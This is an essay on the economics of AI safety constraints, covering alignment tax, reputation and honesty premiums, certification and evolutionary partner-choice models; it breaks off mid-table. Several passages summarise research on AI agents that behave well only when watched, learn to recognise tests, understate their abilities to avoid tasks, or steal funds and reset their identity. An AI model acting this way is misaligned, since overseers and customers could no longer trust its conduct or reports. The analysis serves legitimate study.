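# When Trustworthiness, Safety and Ethical Constraints Become a Competitive Advantage

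## How a costly value can pay for itself

Value overhead is the resources, speed or business that an agent or firm gives up by keeping to its values or safety constraints. An AI company incurs it when it spends months testing a model it could already be selling, when its chatbot refuses a paying customer's request, or when it declines to make the product flatter users even though flattery would keep them subscribed. The idea is older than AI and also applies to any trader who uses honest scales.

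A common argument holds that competition will eliminate values that add costs. If two firms sell the same service and one carries a cost that the other avoids, the leaner firm can charge less, release sooner or invest the savings in growth, and over time it takes most of the market. This is competitive selection, in which the more successful firms, products or agents survive and spread while the others disappear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the worry in its most general form, asking whether good values can compete at all.

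The argument assumes that the overhead produces nothing that selectors want. A selector is anyone whose choice decides who prospers, such as a buyer, an insurer, a regulator or a cooperation partner. If selectors prefer trustworthy actors, the constraint brings in money as well as costing money, and competition may then spread the constraint. This is roughly what Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, hopes for when it speaks of a "race to the top".

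*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which the same rule of conduct can either slow a population's growth or prevent its extinction. Each copy of an AI agent chooses between completing a task and observing the rule. In every generation, the environment rewards one of these choices for all copies. Copies that made that choice reproduce, and the rest leave no descendants. If the environment always rewards the task, a population that always chooses the task outgrows all others. But if it rewards conduct in 20 percent of generations, the task-only population dies out the first time that happens. The population that grows fastest over the long run then sends 80 percent of its copies to the task and 20 percent to conduct, even though a copy following that mixture makes the rewarded choice only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80 percent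 for a copy that always chooses the task.

This result depends heavily on all-or-nothing reproduction, whereas a real company that loses one contract over misconduct seldom loses them all. But for real companies too, selection works against good conduct only where it goes unrewarded.

### Taxes and windfalls

Writers on AI safety have mostly discussed the cost side, under the name "alignment tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what its makers intend), compared with the cost of an unaligned alternative. The cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance. Nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system if the tax is zero. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system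 and none. The researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding the will to pay the tax and reducing it. A third option would be for customers to pay it on the developer's behalf.

The size of the alignment tax depends heavily on what one counts. One measure of lost performance is the extra computing power needed to recover it. If the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to regain its old score, the tax is 100 percent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effort of reaching a safety target from the capability lost in getting there, and uses "tax" only for the loss, measured at a fixed safety level. Without a fixed level, a developer could report a tiny tax by doing hardly any alignment.

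Some recent estimates of how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness are low. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic texts to a model's pretraining data had only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. It also notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is cheap and easy to integrate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the wider evidence, finds that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

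Two terms describe alignment work that also benefits the developer. An "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to raise its profits within three to twelve months. An AI research assistant might qualify if its users stake their reputations on its answers, because they are paying for accuracy. A "negative alignment tax" concerns capability more than money, and means that a system performs better because of its alignment. The main example in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum essay, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Anthropic reported in 2022 that such training made its large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the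 network) lost some ability. Every major developer has since adopted the method, including some that show little interest in safety.

Readers of the essay raised reasonable objections. The people who compare answers reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the gain may come entirely from helpfulness. Refusals still cost something each time the model runs, and users complain about them. Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while a safe version of a transformative system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A technique can therefore pay for itself as a whole while a particular constraint within it loses money, which is a reason to assess each constraint separately.

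### The bookkeeping

Compare a firm that keeps some constraint with a rival identical in every other respect. The constrained firm's net advantage per customer is

$$A = s \cdot g - c - l$$

where *s* is the share of customers who both care about the constraint and can tell which firm keeps it, *g* is the extra profit each of them brings, *c* is the overhead, and *l* is the profit lost with customers who dislike the constraint. Both *c* and *l* are averages over the whole customer base.

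Suppose the constraint adds 3 dollars of overhead per customer and brings in 20 dollars of extra profit from each customer who cares and can tell. If 20 percent of customers care and can tell, and nobody leaves, A is 4 − 3 = +1, and the constraint pays for itself. At 10 percent, A is 2 − 3 = −1. The break-even share is 15 percent. If the share is 20 percent but the constraint drives away 5 percent of customers, each worth 30 dollars in profit, *l* is 1.50 and A falls to −0.50. The firm would then need 22.5 percent of its customers to care and be able to tell in order to break even. A small group of annoyed customers can outweigh a much larger group of appreciative ones, because the firm loses all its profit from a customer who leaves but gains only a premium from one who approves.

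Whether buyers can tell which firms are responsible matters as much as whether they care. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27 percent felt they had in-house expertise on the subject. If these had been customers, *s* could have been at most 27 percent, and as low as zero if the two groups did not overlap. The sample is small, and the paper comes from an organisation arguing for certification, but the mechanism it describes is well established. In what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a careful firm cannot charge for its care.

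Some of the return can also come from avoiding accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that build on one provider's language model. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, harming the agency's reputation or incurring penalties. In the formula, savings on such accidents reduce *c*. An agency that cuts its accident costs also takes sales from its rivals. If the agencies planned together, they would ignore this gain because it only moves money among them. Competition therefore generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With five firms and a substitutability of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means interchangeable services, the incentive in the model is about 2.3 times as strong as it would be if the firms planned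 together.

That result contradicts the common argument, but it has limits. More competitors also reduce profits, which can lower total safety spending. The provider may underinvest because its safety work benefits every agency, and it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy considers ordinary errors whose costs fall on the firm that deployed the model, not catastrophic risks.

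### Whom the constraint protects

Whether a constraint attracts customers depends on whom a failure harms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains examples of several kinds of constraint.

Demand should be strongest for constraints that protect the buyer. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions hidden in an email or a web page as information rather than commands, which makes it harder for an outsider to hijack a customer's agent. Claude should also say so when it cannot find a real fix for faulty code, rather than rig the tests to pass. Buyers suffer from failures like these, will often find out about them, and have good reason to pay a seller who prevents them.

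Other constraints, such as refusing to help with weapons, protect third parties. Economists call harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts externalities among the market failures in AI and gives the example of sexual images made of people without their consent, where the harm to victims never appears in the developer's accounts. Most buyers don't want harmful help and gain nothing when the system refuses to give it, so *s·g* is close to zero and A is near −*c*, or somewhat worse if the system also refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic concedes the point about excess caution, writing that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and in most cases costly.

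Constraints that protect other people against the buyer are the hardest to sell. A business that builds a product on Claude cannot override certain entitlements of that product's users, and Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with the other side when it negotiates for someone. In these cases the person who pays for the system gets less of what they wanted, so *l* may be large and demand may well be negative. But a counterpart who knows that an agent will not lie may deal with it more readily, and the buyer then gains from the restraint.

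The best-known evidence on constraints that work against the buyer comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people about self-driving cars programmed to minimise casualties, even by sacrificing their passengers. Respondents praised such cars and were glad to have them on the road, but did not want to buy one themselves. Although these were only stated intentions about a hypothetical purchase, they suggest that estimating *s* from an opinion poll is risky, because people can approve of a constraint as members of the public and avoid it as customers.

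What companies spend to protect themselves can sometimes fund protection for everyone else. *The case for AGI safety products*, by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies will pay to stop their AI systems leaking private data or falling to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), and that some of the same monitoring and access controls would help against a model that covertly works against its operators. Hobbhahn has a stake in this, since Apollo was becoming a company that sells such tools, but is frank about the danger of getting "pulled sideways". A firm that sets out to sell safety tests may drift towards capability tests if customers pay more for them.

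### Value, behaviour and appearance

An agent holds a value if the value governs its choices, including those nobody will ever see. It behaves as if it held the value if it always acts rightly, for any reason, including profit. It appears to hold the value if it acts rightly whenever someone is watching. A buyer can ignore the difference between the first two for as long as the agent's reasons for behaving well last, but an agent that only appears to hold the value can harm the buyer immediately.

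Selectors act only on what they can observe, so they directly reward only the appearance of trustworthiness. How much they also reward trustworthy behaviour depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that someone who can punish a breach of trust notices it.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding argument about AI training, starting from drivers who brake for a speed camera and accelerate after it. An AI agent might handle email and negotiate a deal under orders never to disclose the private content of messages. One version always obeys, while another obeys only when a breach would be discovered. If a reviewer would catch any breach, both versions act alike and receive the same reward. If the reviewer would miss it and disclosure is the only way to close the deal, the second version closes the deal and receives more reward. Training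 that rewards results therefore favours the second version, and the advantage grows as developers reward finished tasks more heavily. A customer who counts closed deals and never learns of the leak would also choose the second version.

The claim is about what training favours, and a given model may still turn out better than that. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue similarly in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that quite different motives can produce equally successful behaviour, and that selection on behaviour cannot separate them. They add that training rarely pushes a model all the way to the most rewarded behaviour, so dispositions from its earlier learning can survive, and that developers also check models against signals they did not train on. However, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that selection also favours the ability to recognise a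 test, much as predation favours camouflage in prey. A premium for trustworthiness can therefore end up rewarding models that recognise tests and behave well only during them.

For the most serious prohibitions, Baum and colleagues want developers to remove the forbidden action from the system's options rather than rely on the system to choose not to take it. This also has commercial value, because customers can inspect access controls but not a system's motives.

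The four selectors differ in what they can see and what they can withhold. Buyers see the product in use and can refuse to buy or renew. Insurers see claims, can ask for records before they quote, and can refuse cover or make it unaffordable. Regulators can compel disclosure and withhold permission to sell. A cooperation partner, whether a firm or another AI agent, can draw on past dealings and can withhold a joint venture, shared information or a delegated task. Insurers and regulators matter most for harms to third parties, because the victims' losses can reach them as claims and complaints even when the buyer is unaffected. Evidence on when selectors use these powers to favour the trustworthy comes from formal models, experiments with people, the history of older markets, experiments with AI users and AI agents, and the conduct of today's AI customers, insurers and regulators.

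## Economic models of reputation: when honesty earns more than cheating

A market for lemons can deprive careful firms of their reward and can even stop trade altogether. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a stock of used cars whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth exactly its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows how good a particular car is, so all the cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners of cars better than 1 keep them. The cars left on offer have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because more owners then withdraw their cars. Whatever the price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of it to a buyer, so no trade takes place.

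Akerlof concluded that dishonesty causes losses beyond the money cheats take from their victims, because it also prevents honest sales that would have benefited both sides. He listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by shopping elsewhere. Economists later worked out how much a seller must stand to lose from that retaliation to stay honest.

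### The honesty premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that buyers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. They also assume that courts don't enforce contracts and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. If price equals cost, as it does under textbook competition, firms still cheat because they have no future profit to lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they don't expect to get. Sellers stay honest only if the price remains far enough above cost that the profit from future sales exceeds the gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" paid by customers.

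This margin is the honesty premium. Suppose a seller charges *p* for something that costs *c*<sub>H</sub> to make well and *c*<sub>L</sub> to make badly, and buyers cannot tell which they are getting. In each period, buyers discover a bad version with probability *q*, and once they do, nobody buys from that seller again. The discount factor *δ* is what a dollar earned next period is worth today. It is lower for a seller who needs cash quickly or may soon be out of business.

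An honest seller earns *p* − *c*<sub>H</sub> in every period, which is worth

$$V_H = \frac{p - c_H}{1-\delta}$$

A cheat earns *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> now and reaches the next period undiscovered with probability 1 − *q*. The value of cheating therefore satisfies V<sub>C</sub> = (*p* − *c*<sub>L</sub>) + *δ*(1 − *q*)V<sub>C</sub>, which gives

$$V_C = \frac{p - c_L}{1-\delta(1-q)}$$

Honesty pays if V<sub>H</sub> is at least V<sub>C</sub>. Multiplying out gives

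$$(p-c_H)(1-\delta+\delta q) \ge (p-c_L)(1-\delta)$$

Subtracting (*p* − *c*<sub>H</sub>)(1 − *δ*) from both sides leaves *δq*(*p* − *c*<sub>H</sub>) on the left and (1 − *δ*)(*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>) on the right, so

$$p - c_H \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta q}\,(c_H - c_L)$$

Shapiro's 1980 working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (published as a journal article in 1983) derives an equivalent formula, with an interest rate in place of the discount factor. If good work costs 10 dollars and bad work costs 6, the premiums are as follows.

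| Discount factor *δ* | Detection rate *q* | Premium needed | Lowest honest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.44 | 10.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.44 | 14.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.00 | 14.00 |

For honesty to earn more than cheating, a patient seller whose customers always notice cheating needs a margin of less than 5 percent of cost. If customers notice only a tenth of the time, the seller needs a margin ten times as large. An impatient seller needs nearly that much even when customers always notice.

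### When the premium survives

Shapiro suggests that how often people buy may be the most important influence on the premium. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year and with immediate detection, the premium in this example is about $0.03 for something people buy monthly and $6.37 for something they buy once a decade. In this respect, an AI subscription that renews every month favors honesty more than a single large procurement does.

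Reputation also depends on an open-ended future. If everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, the firm will cheat on that sale because it has no future business to lose. Buyers expect this and pay only for minimum quality, so the firm has no reason to be honest on the previous sale either, or on any sale before that. Klein and Leffler note that this unravelling requires a known date, and that an uncertain end can still support honesty. Whether real sellers cheat more as they near retirement is an empirical question. An AI developer convinced that the next release would settle the market would be in nearly the same position as a firm making its last sale.

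In these models, competitors attracted by the premium cannot undercut it, because buyers know roughly what quality costs and take a price below the minimum that keeps firms honest as a sign of cheating. Klein and Leffler expect firms to compete instead by spending the premium on things they cannot resell, such as advertising or a luxurious shopfront. A firm loses that investment if its customers leave, so the spending gives it a reason to stay honest. Customers who don't know a firm's costs can also take heavy spending as a sign that the firm earns a premium it would lose by cheating.

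Shapiro gives a different account of entry, in which a newcomer has no reputation and so must sell good work at the price of bad work, losing 4 dollars on the first sale. With *δ* = 0.9 and full detection, the later premiums of 0.44 dollars per period are worth 4 dollars at the time of entry, so the newcomer breaks even. An established firm's high profits are therefore a return on its early losses, although they may look like market power in its accounts.

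Buyers' distrust of newcomers also limits what a cheat can gain by changing names, because the cheat must pay the 4 dollars again. Honest newcomers pay it too. Klein and Leffler avoid the issue by assuming that a disgraced firm cannot return to the industry, which is doubtful for software agents. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that manages other people's money for fees and can steal that money and start again under a new identity.

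In this model, a good reputation increases both the reward for honesty and the temptation to cheat. Suppose an agent earns a 5 percent fee, could steal half of the money it handles, and must pay 100 dollars to start again under a new identity. If it handles 200 dollars, theft yields nothing after the restart cost, while honest work earns 10 dollars before expenses. If it handles 1,000 dollars, theft yields 400 dollars and honest work 50. Honesty is then more profitable only if future fees exceed the extra 350 dollars from theft, and they may not if the agent can quickly regain customers under a new identity. A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct, similar to the warrants in some simulated markets, can reduce the temptation, but it also ties up honest agents' money.

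Klein and Leffler's argument also depends on how fast a cheating firm can expand. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it holds only if cheating increases the firm's output by no more than about 20 times what it would sell honestly. A factory runs out of capacity long before that. Software is much easier to copy, so an AI seller might sign up a very large number of customers before word of the cheating spread, although each would still need computing power.

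### What buyers can find out

The detection rate depends on the kind of quality. Buyers can check a search quality, such as a shirt's colour, before paying. They discover an experience quality, such as the taste of a restaurant meal, through use, and the repeat-business models mainly concern goods with such qualities. They cannot judge a credence quality even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair may never learn whether it needed the new part. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives financial, medical and legal services as prominent examples of credence goods and notes that language models already provide some of these services.

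An AI product has all three kinds of trait. A customer can compare subscription prices before signing up, and will notice crashes, code that fails to run and refusals of ordinary requests while using the product. The soundness of medical advice is often a credence trait, because patients can recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice. A hidden aim is the extreme case, because a system that rarely acted on it could satisfy a customer for years. Shapiro's own example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase is a safety feature. At a detection rate of one in a thousand, the premium in the earlier example would be $444 on a product that costs $10 to make, and few buyers would pay it.

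Reputation still rewards quality somewhat when buyers can judge it only imperfectly after use. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that higher-quality firms then end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that because reputation rewards quality only after a delay, a seller who sets quality permanently will choose a lower level than if buyers were fully informed.

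Some of the evidence needed to judge an AI system's advice may never be produced. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a system that tells a user how confident it is before the user decides whether to delegate a task to it. If the system reports low confidence and the user therefore keeps the task, nobody learns whether the system would have succeeded. Overconfidence therefore shows up in failed tasks, but a system that understates its abilities to avoid a task is unlikely to be caught. The user can detect this only by occasionally delegating against the system's advice or by testing it separately.

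Third parties can investigate what an individual customer cannot. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models AI creators who choose whether to pay the extra cost of safety, and users who can adopt the product, refuse it or follow a media outlet's recommendation. An outlet that investigates passes on what it finds about a creator's practices, while one that doesn't recommends at random, so detection depends on someone investigating. This paper comes closest to applying reputation theory to AI developers themselves, since *Tempting the Agent* and *The Confidence Game* concern the conduct of AI agents.

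A seller's prices can remove the reason to lie. A mechanic who earns the same profit on a small repair as on a large one has nothing to gain by recommending the wrong one, provided the customer can verify which repair took place. However, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that verifiability often failed to sustain trade in earlier experiments, contrary to the theory.

### Certification and who pays for it

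A certifier inspects what buyers cannot see and vouches for it, so buyers can check for a certificate before paying. In theory, sellers might not need a certifier if they can prove their quality at no cost. The best firm does so, the next best follows to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and eventually only the worst has a reason to stay silent. Economists also call this unravelling, though here it helps buyers. In practice, sellers choose what to reveal, and an AI company can publish its best benchmark scores while saying little about its system's limitations.

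*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much disclosure helps people choose between AI systems. Participants could delegate tasks, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, to a system from a pool of ten, some of them poor. When they saw each system's accuracy score but not a second score for the quality of its data, their choices improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the pool. When participants saw both scores, they avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time and lost about 20 percent compared with delegating everything. Honest sellers may therefore still lose business when buyers have accurate information but make too little use of it.

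A certificate also moves the problem of trust to the certifier. Akerlof observed that a certifier must be credible. In his example, employers discount the qualifications of good students from unreliable schools. A buyer who cannot judge an AI system's hidden aims can hardly judge whether an auditor looked for them properly, so an audit is itself a credence good.

The difficulty increases when the seller pays, as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, because the seller can switch to a more lenient firm. The auditor therefore needs an honesty premium too. Suppose an auditor can gain 50,000 dollars a year by passing clients it ought to fail, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that this ends its business. With *δ* = 0.9, it must earn an annual profit of at least about 111,000 dollars from honest work for cheating not to be more profitable. Competition among auditors for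 clients reduces that profit, which makes the certificate less valuable. Payment by buyers or from a common fund would reduce the seller's influence, though buyers then have a reason to let others pay.

### When informed buyers do not mind

Reputation gives a seller no reason to avoid harming third parties if the buyers don't object. Someone who buys an AI system to write convincing spam knows exactly what it does and has no reason to leave the seller over it. If the system works well, other spammers will want to buy it too.

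Suppose that buyers learn of a harm to outsiders at once, but only a fraction *w* of them leave for good. A seller who avoids the harm earns *p* − *c*<sub>H</sub> from everyone in every period. A seller who causes it earns *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> from everyone in the first period and from the remaining 1 − *w* afterwards. Avoiding the harm pays if

$$p - c_H \ge \frac{1-\delta w}{\delta w}\,(c_H - c_L)$$

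With the same costs and *δ* = 0.9, the required margin is 0.44 dollars if everyone leaves, 4.89 if half leave and 40.44 if a tenth leave. The last figure is about nine times the margin required when all buyers care but detect cheating only a tenth of the time, because poor detection only delays the loss of customers, while those who don't mind cheating never leave. As *w* approaches zero, no margin is large enough and better information cannot help. The remaining options are to change what buyers want or make the seller pay for the harm. In Tsoy's model of firms that build on a language model, higher fines for accidents raise safety investment but reduce profits from using the language model, which may slow its adoption.

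### Shleifer's opposing case

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer argues that competition often spreads the conduct people blame on greed. He assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and spend more on it when they are richer. If one shoemaker hires children and lowers its prices, its rivals' incomes fall. With less to spend on ethical conduct, they either hire children too or go out of business.

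Shleifer applies the argument to corruption, executive pay, misleading company accounts and commercial ventures by universities. In one form of corruption, an official takes a bribe to reduce a firm's taxes. The firm passes some of the saving on to its customers, and competitors must bribe officials as well or lose sales. Neither the official nor the firm has any reason to tell the police, so the bribery is rarely detected.

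Shleifer rejects the argument, made by some economists, that markets cure problems such as child labor in the long run because firms that don't hire children can charge more once public opinion turns. He argues that most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them, and that a subcontractor that refuses to hire children will fail before opinion changes. Persuasion works better on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, which has a valuable brand. Shleifer expects regulation to do little where enforcement is weak.

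Shleifer agrees with Klein and Leffler that firms need a profit margin to behave well. They disagree about whether that margin survives competition, mostly because they consider different harms. Klein and Leffler's customers want quality and refuse a price too low to support it, but Shleifer's shoe buyers accept the low price because the harm falls on someone else.

Large, diversified companies may find the margin easier to keep. In *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, Rasmusen (2012) extends Klein and Leffler's model and finds that a firm with a monopoly on one product can put its reputation behind another. The firm may then make high quality credible at a lower price than existing competitors can. For example, a company that dominated office software might sell a trusted AI assistant more cheaply than a new firm could. Customers gain in the model if several monopolists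 compete this way, but an honest specialist may lose the market.

Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to promote ethical behaviour in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth. Richer societies spend more on ethical conduct, through both private choices and law enforcement, and their idea of what is ethical shifts towards cooperation and the inclusion of outsiders. This argument concerns whole societies over long periods, so it does not help the subcontractor who refuses to hire children today. Growth would also come too late for irreversible harms.

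Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the claim that competition erodes morality even in the short run. They find that intense competition does not crowd out ethics among suppliers who judge an action by its consequences, and does not change the behaviour of profitable suppliers. However, it may lower the standards of non-profits and of suppliers who are especially ethical, and they conclude that such organisations may need protection in the marketplace.

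## Evolutionary models: why the reward depends on how common trustworthiness is

In the reputation models, the detection rate is fixed. In practice, buyers decide how closely to check sellers, and they have little reason to check when nearly every seller is honest. As honest sellers become more common, cheating can therefore become more profitable, which reduces the relative reward for being trustworthy. This is an example of frequency dependence, where the payoff of a trait changes with how common the trait is.

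Biologists and economists study such feedback with evolutionary game theory. Each member of a population follows a strategy, such as always keeping promises, and the strategies that earn more spread, often because others copy them. The theory does not assume that people work out their best move.

### The price of looking

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why a conscience might be worth having. A blush can expose and embarrass a liar, but people known to blush are safer partners when trust is required. Someone who will predictably feel too guilty to cheat can make agreements that a purely calculating person cannot, because everyone expects the calculating person to break them when doing so is advantageous.

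In an example from Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988), two people can start a business together, and either could cheat the other without getting caught. Two honest partners, whom Frank calls cooperators, earn 4 each. Two cheats, or defectors, earn 2 each. If a cooperator teams up with a defector, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator nothing.

Let *h* be the share of cooperators. If the two types look alike, people pair up at random, so a cooperator earns 4*h* on average and a defector earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*. Defectors always earn 2 more, so cooperators die out. If everyone could tell the types apart, cooperators would deal only with one another and earn 4. Defectors would be left to deal with one another and earn 2, so they would die out.

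Cooperators and defectors can coexist in a stable mixture when checking partners takes effort. Suppose cooperators carry a visible sign, but examining prospective partners closely enough to read it reduces a cooperator's payoff by 1. A cooperator who looks finds another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3, while one who doesn't look earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. Looking is worthwhile only if *h* is below 75 percent. Above that level, cooperators stop looking, so defectors earn more and multiply. Below it, cooperators look, defectors earn only 2, and their numbers fall. The population settles at three cooperators for every defector, and neither type can take over because each does best when it is scarce.

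In this example, the share of defectors equals the cost of looking divided by 4, so cutting that cost from 1 to 0.4 would cut their share from 25 to 10 percent. Frank concludes more generally in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that the more it costs to detect character, the more defectors a society will have. The high earnings from trust give defectors something to exploit.

Cooperators do worse when the sign is unreliable. If one in ten of the partners they approve is really a defector, a cooperator who looks earns an average of 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. Defectors who are approved by mistake earn 6, and the rest earn 2. The two types earn the same when 60 percent of the population are cooperators. Of every 100 people, 40 are then defectors, six of whom have fooled a cooperator, so defectors also average (6 × 6 + 34 × 2) / 40 = 2.6.

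A sign can also stop working if defectors learn to fake it. A defector who could do so would earn 6 in every deal, so selection favours better fakes. If the fakes became perfect, cooperators would again die out. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) doubts that people can reliably signal their dispositions, through involuntary facial expressions or otherwise.

In *The Rational Bully*, David Friedman takes a middle position, suggesting that other people can read our preferences, but only imperfectly. His example is employee theft, which usually costs the employer more than it brings the thief. Suppose an employee steals goods that cost the employer 1,000 dollars and sells them for 400, and the employer spends another 200 dollars on guarding against theft. An employer who could recognise an honest applicant could pay up to 1,200 dollars more in wages without losing money. That is three times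 what the thief earns, so honesty would be in the worker's narrow self-interest if employers could see it.

### Hidden and visible preferences

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a more general version of this point in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, people meet in pairs and act on whatever preferences they have, including any taste for fairness or revenge, but only material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

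If people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population more on average. A stable outcome under hidden preferences must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that nobody could earn more by changing only their own behaviour. In Frank's business venture, cheating earns 6 instead of 4 against an honest partner and 2 instead of 0 against a cheat, so mutual cheating is the only stable outcome when preferences are hidden. It cannot be stable when they are visible, because two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn only 2.

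The results also hold when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost completely hidden, at least for outcomes in which everyone takes a definite action. However, some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if there is even a tiny chance of seeing those preferences.

These theorems imply that a value in the strict sense, one that governs choices nobody sees, must be observable to benefit its holder overall. The holder loses something in every hidden choice and can recover the loss only if partners recognise the value and treat the holder differently. Partners can learn little about an AI system's values from its manner, because a developer can train a warm or scrupulous tone into almost any system.

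Efficiency here also does not count harm to third parties, so two burglars who can see that neither will betray the other reach an efficient outcome.

### Choosing partners

Partner choice is selection that occurs when agents choose whom to deal with and leave those they distrust. In the 1990s, the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein described it in terms of "biological markets", in which animals trade goods and services such as grooming, food or protection. An animal that can go elsewhere gets better treatment, and animals of a scarce kind can demand more from those that need them. Redouan Bshary later found that cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, tend to serve clients that visit several cleaners before resident clients that have only one, which fits this account.

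Partner choice makes meetings less random. Suppose that in Frank's example people find their own kind in a fraction *a* of their deals and pair up by chance in the rest. A cooperator earns 4*a* + 4(1 − *a*)*h* and a defector earns 2 + 4(1 − *a*)*h*. The terms containing *h* are the same, so cooperators earn more whenever *a* is above one half, however many honest people there are. Partner choice that works well enough can therefore remove the frequency dependence. In markets where honest people are scarce, they may also be able to charge a premium for their honesty, though it shrinks as their numbers grow.

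In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber use partner choice to explain human fairness. People who take too much of a joint gain lose their partners to someone less greedy, and people who accept too little do worse than they could elsewhere. If everybody has similar alternatives, competition to be chosen as a partner pushes towards an even split. Baumard, André and Sperber also argue that the safest way to look like a good partner is to be one. Someone who behaves well only when observed will sooner or later misjudge whether anyone is watching, and the loss of future partners can easily outweigh the small gains from cheating.

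That last step depends on how often the calculating partner misjudges, and an AI system that recognised tests very reliably would rarely do so. The argument for an even split also depends on having comparable alternatives, which a customer with only one possible supplier lacks, as the resident fish does.

The freedom to refuse an interaction helps sustain cooperation even when people know nothing about a partner's character. In *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, Beraldo and Sugden study anonymous encounters that resemble Frank's business venture, except that people may decline to take part. The gain from mutual cooperation also varies at random and sometimes exceeds what someone could gain by cheating. Under mild conditions, some cooperation survives in equilibrium. If cheating becomes too common, people decline to take part, which limits how far cheating can spread.

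### A checking game

The same feedback occurs in a market where buyers can inspect products before buying them. A buyer who buys an unsafe product without checking it loses *L* = 20. A check costs *k* = 1 and always reveals an unsafe product, which the buyer then refuses. A supplier earns a profit of *π* = 10 on a sale, less a value overhead of *c* = 2 if it makes the product safe.

Let *u* be the share of suppliers that are unsafe and *q* the share of buyers who check. A buyer who doesn't check loses 20*u* on average, so checking is worthwhile only if 20*u* exceeds 1. A safe supplier earns 10 − 2 = 8, while an unsafe one earns 10 from each buyer who doesn't check and nothing from the others, or 10(1 − *q*) on average. Both sides are indifferent at

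$$u^* = \frac{k}{L} = 5\%, \qquad q^* = \frac{c}{\pi} = 20\%$$

The buyers' figures therefore determine how many suppliers are unsafe, and the suppliers' figures determine how many buyers check. This has some odd consequences.

| Change | Buyers who check | Unsafe suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
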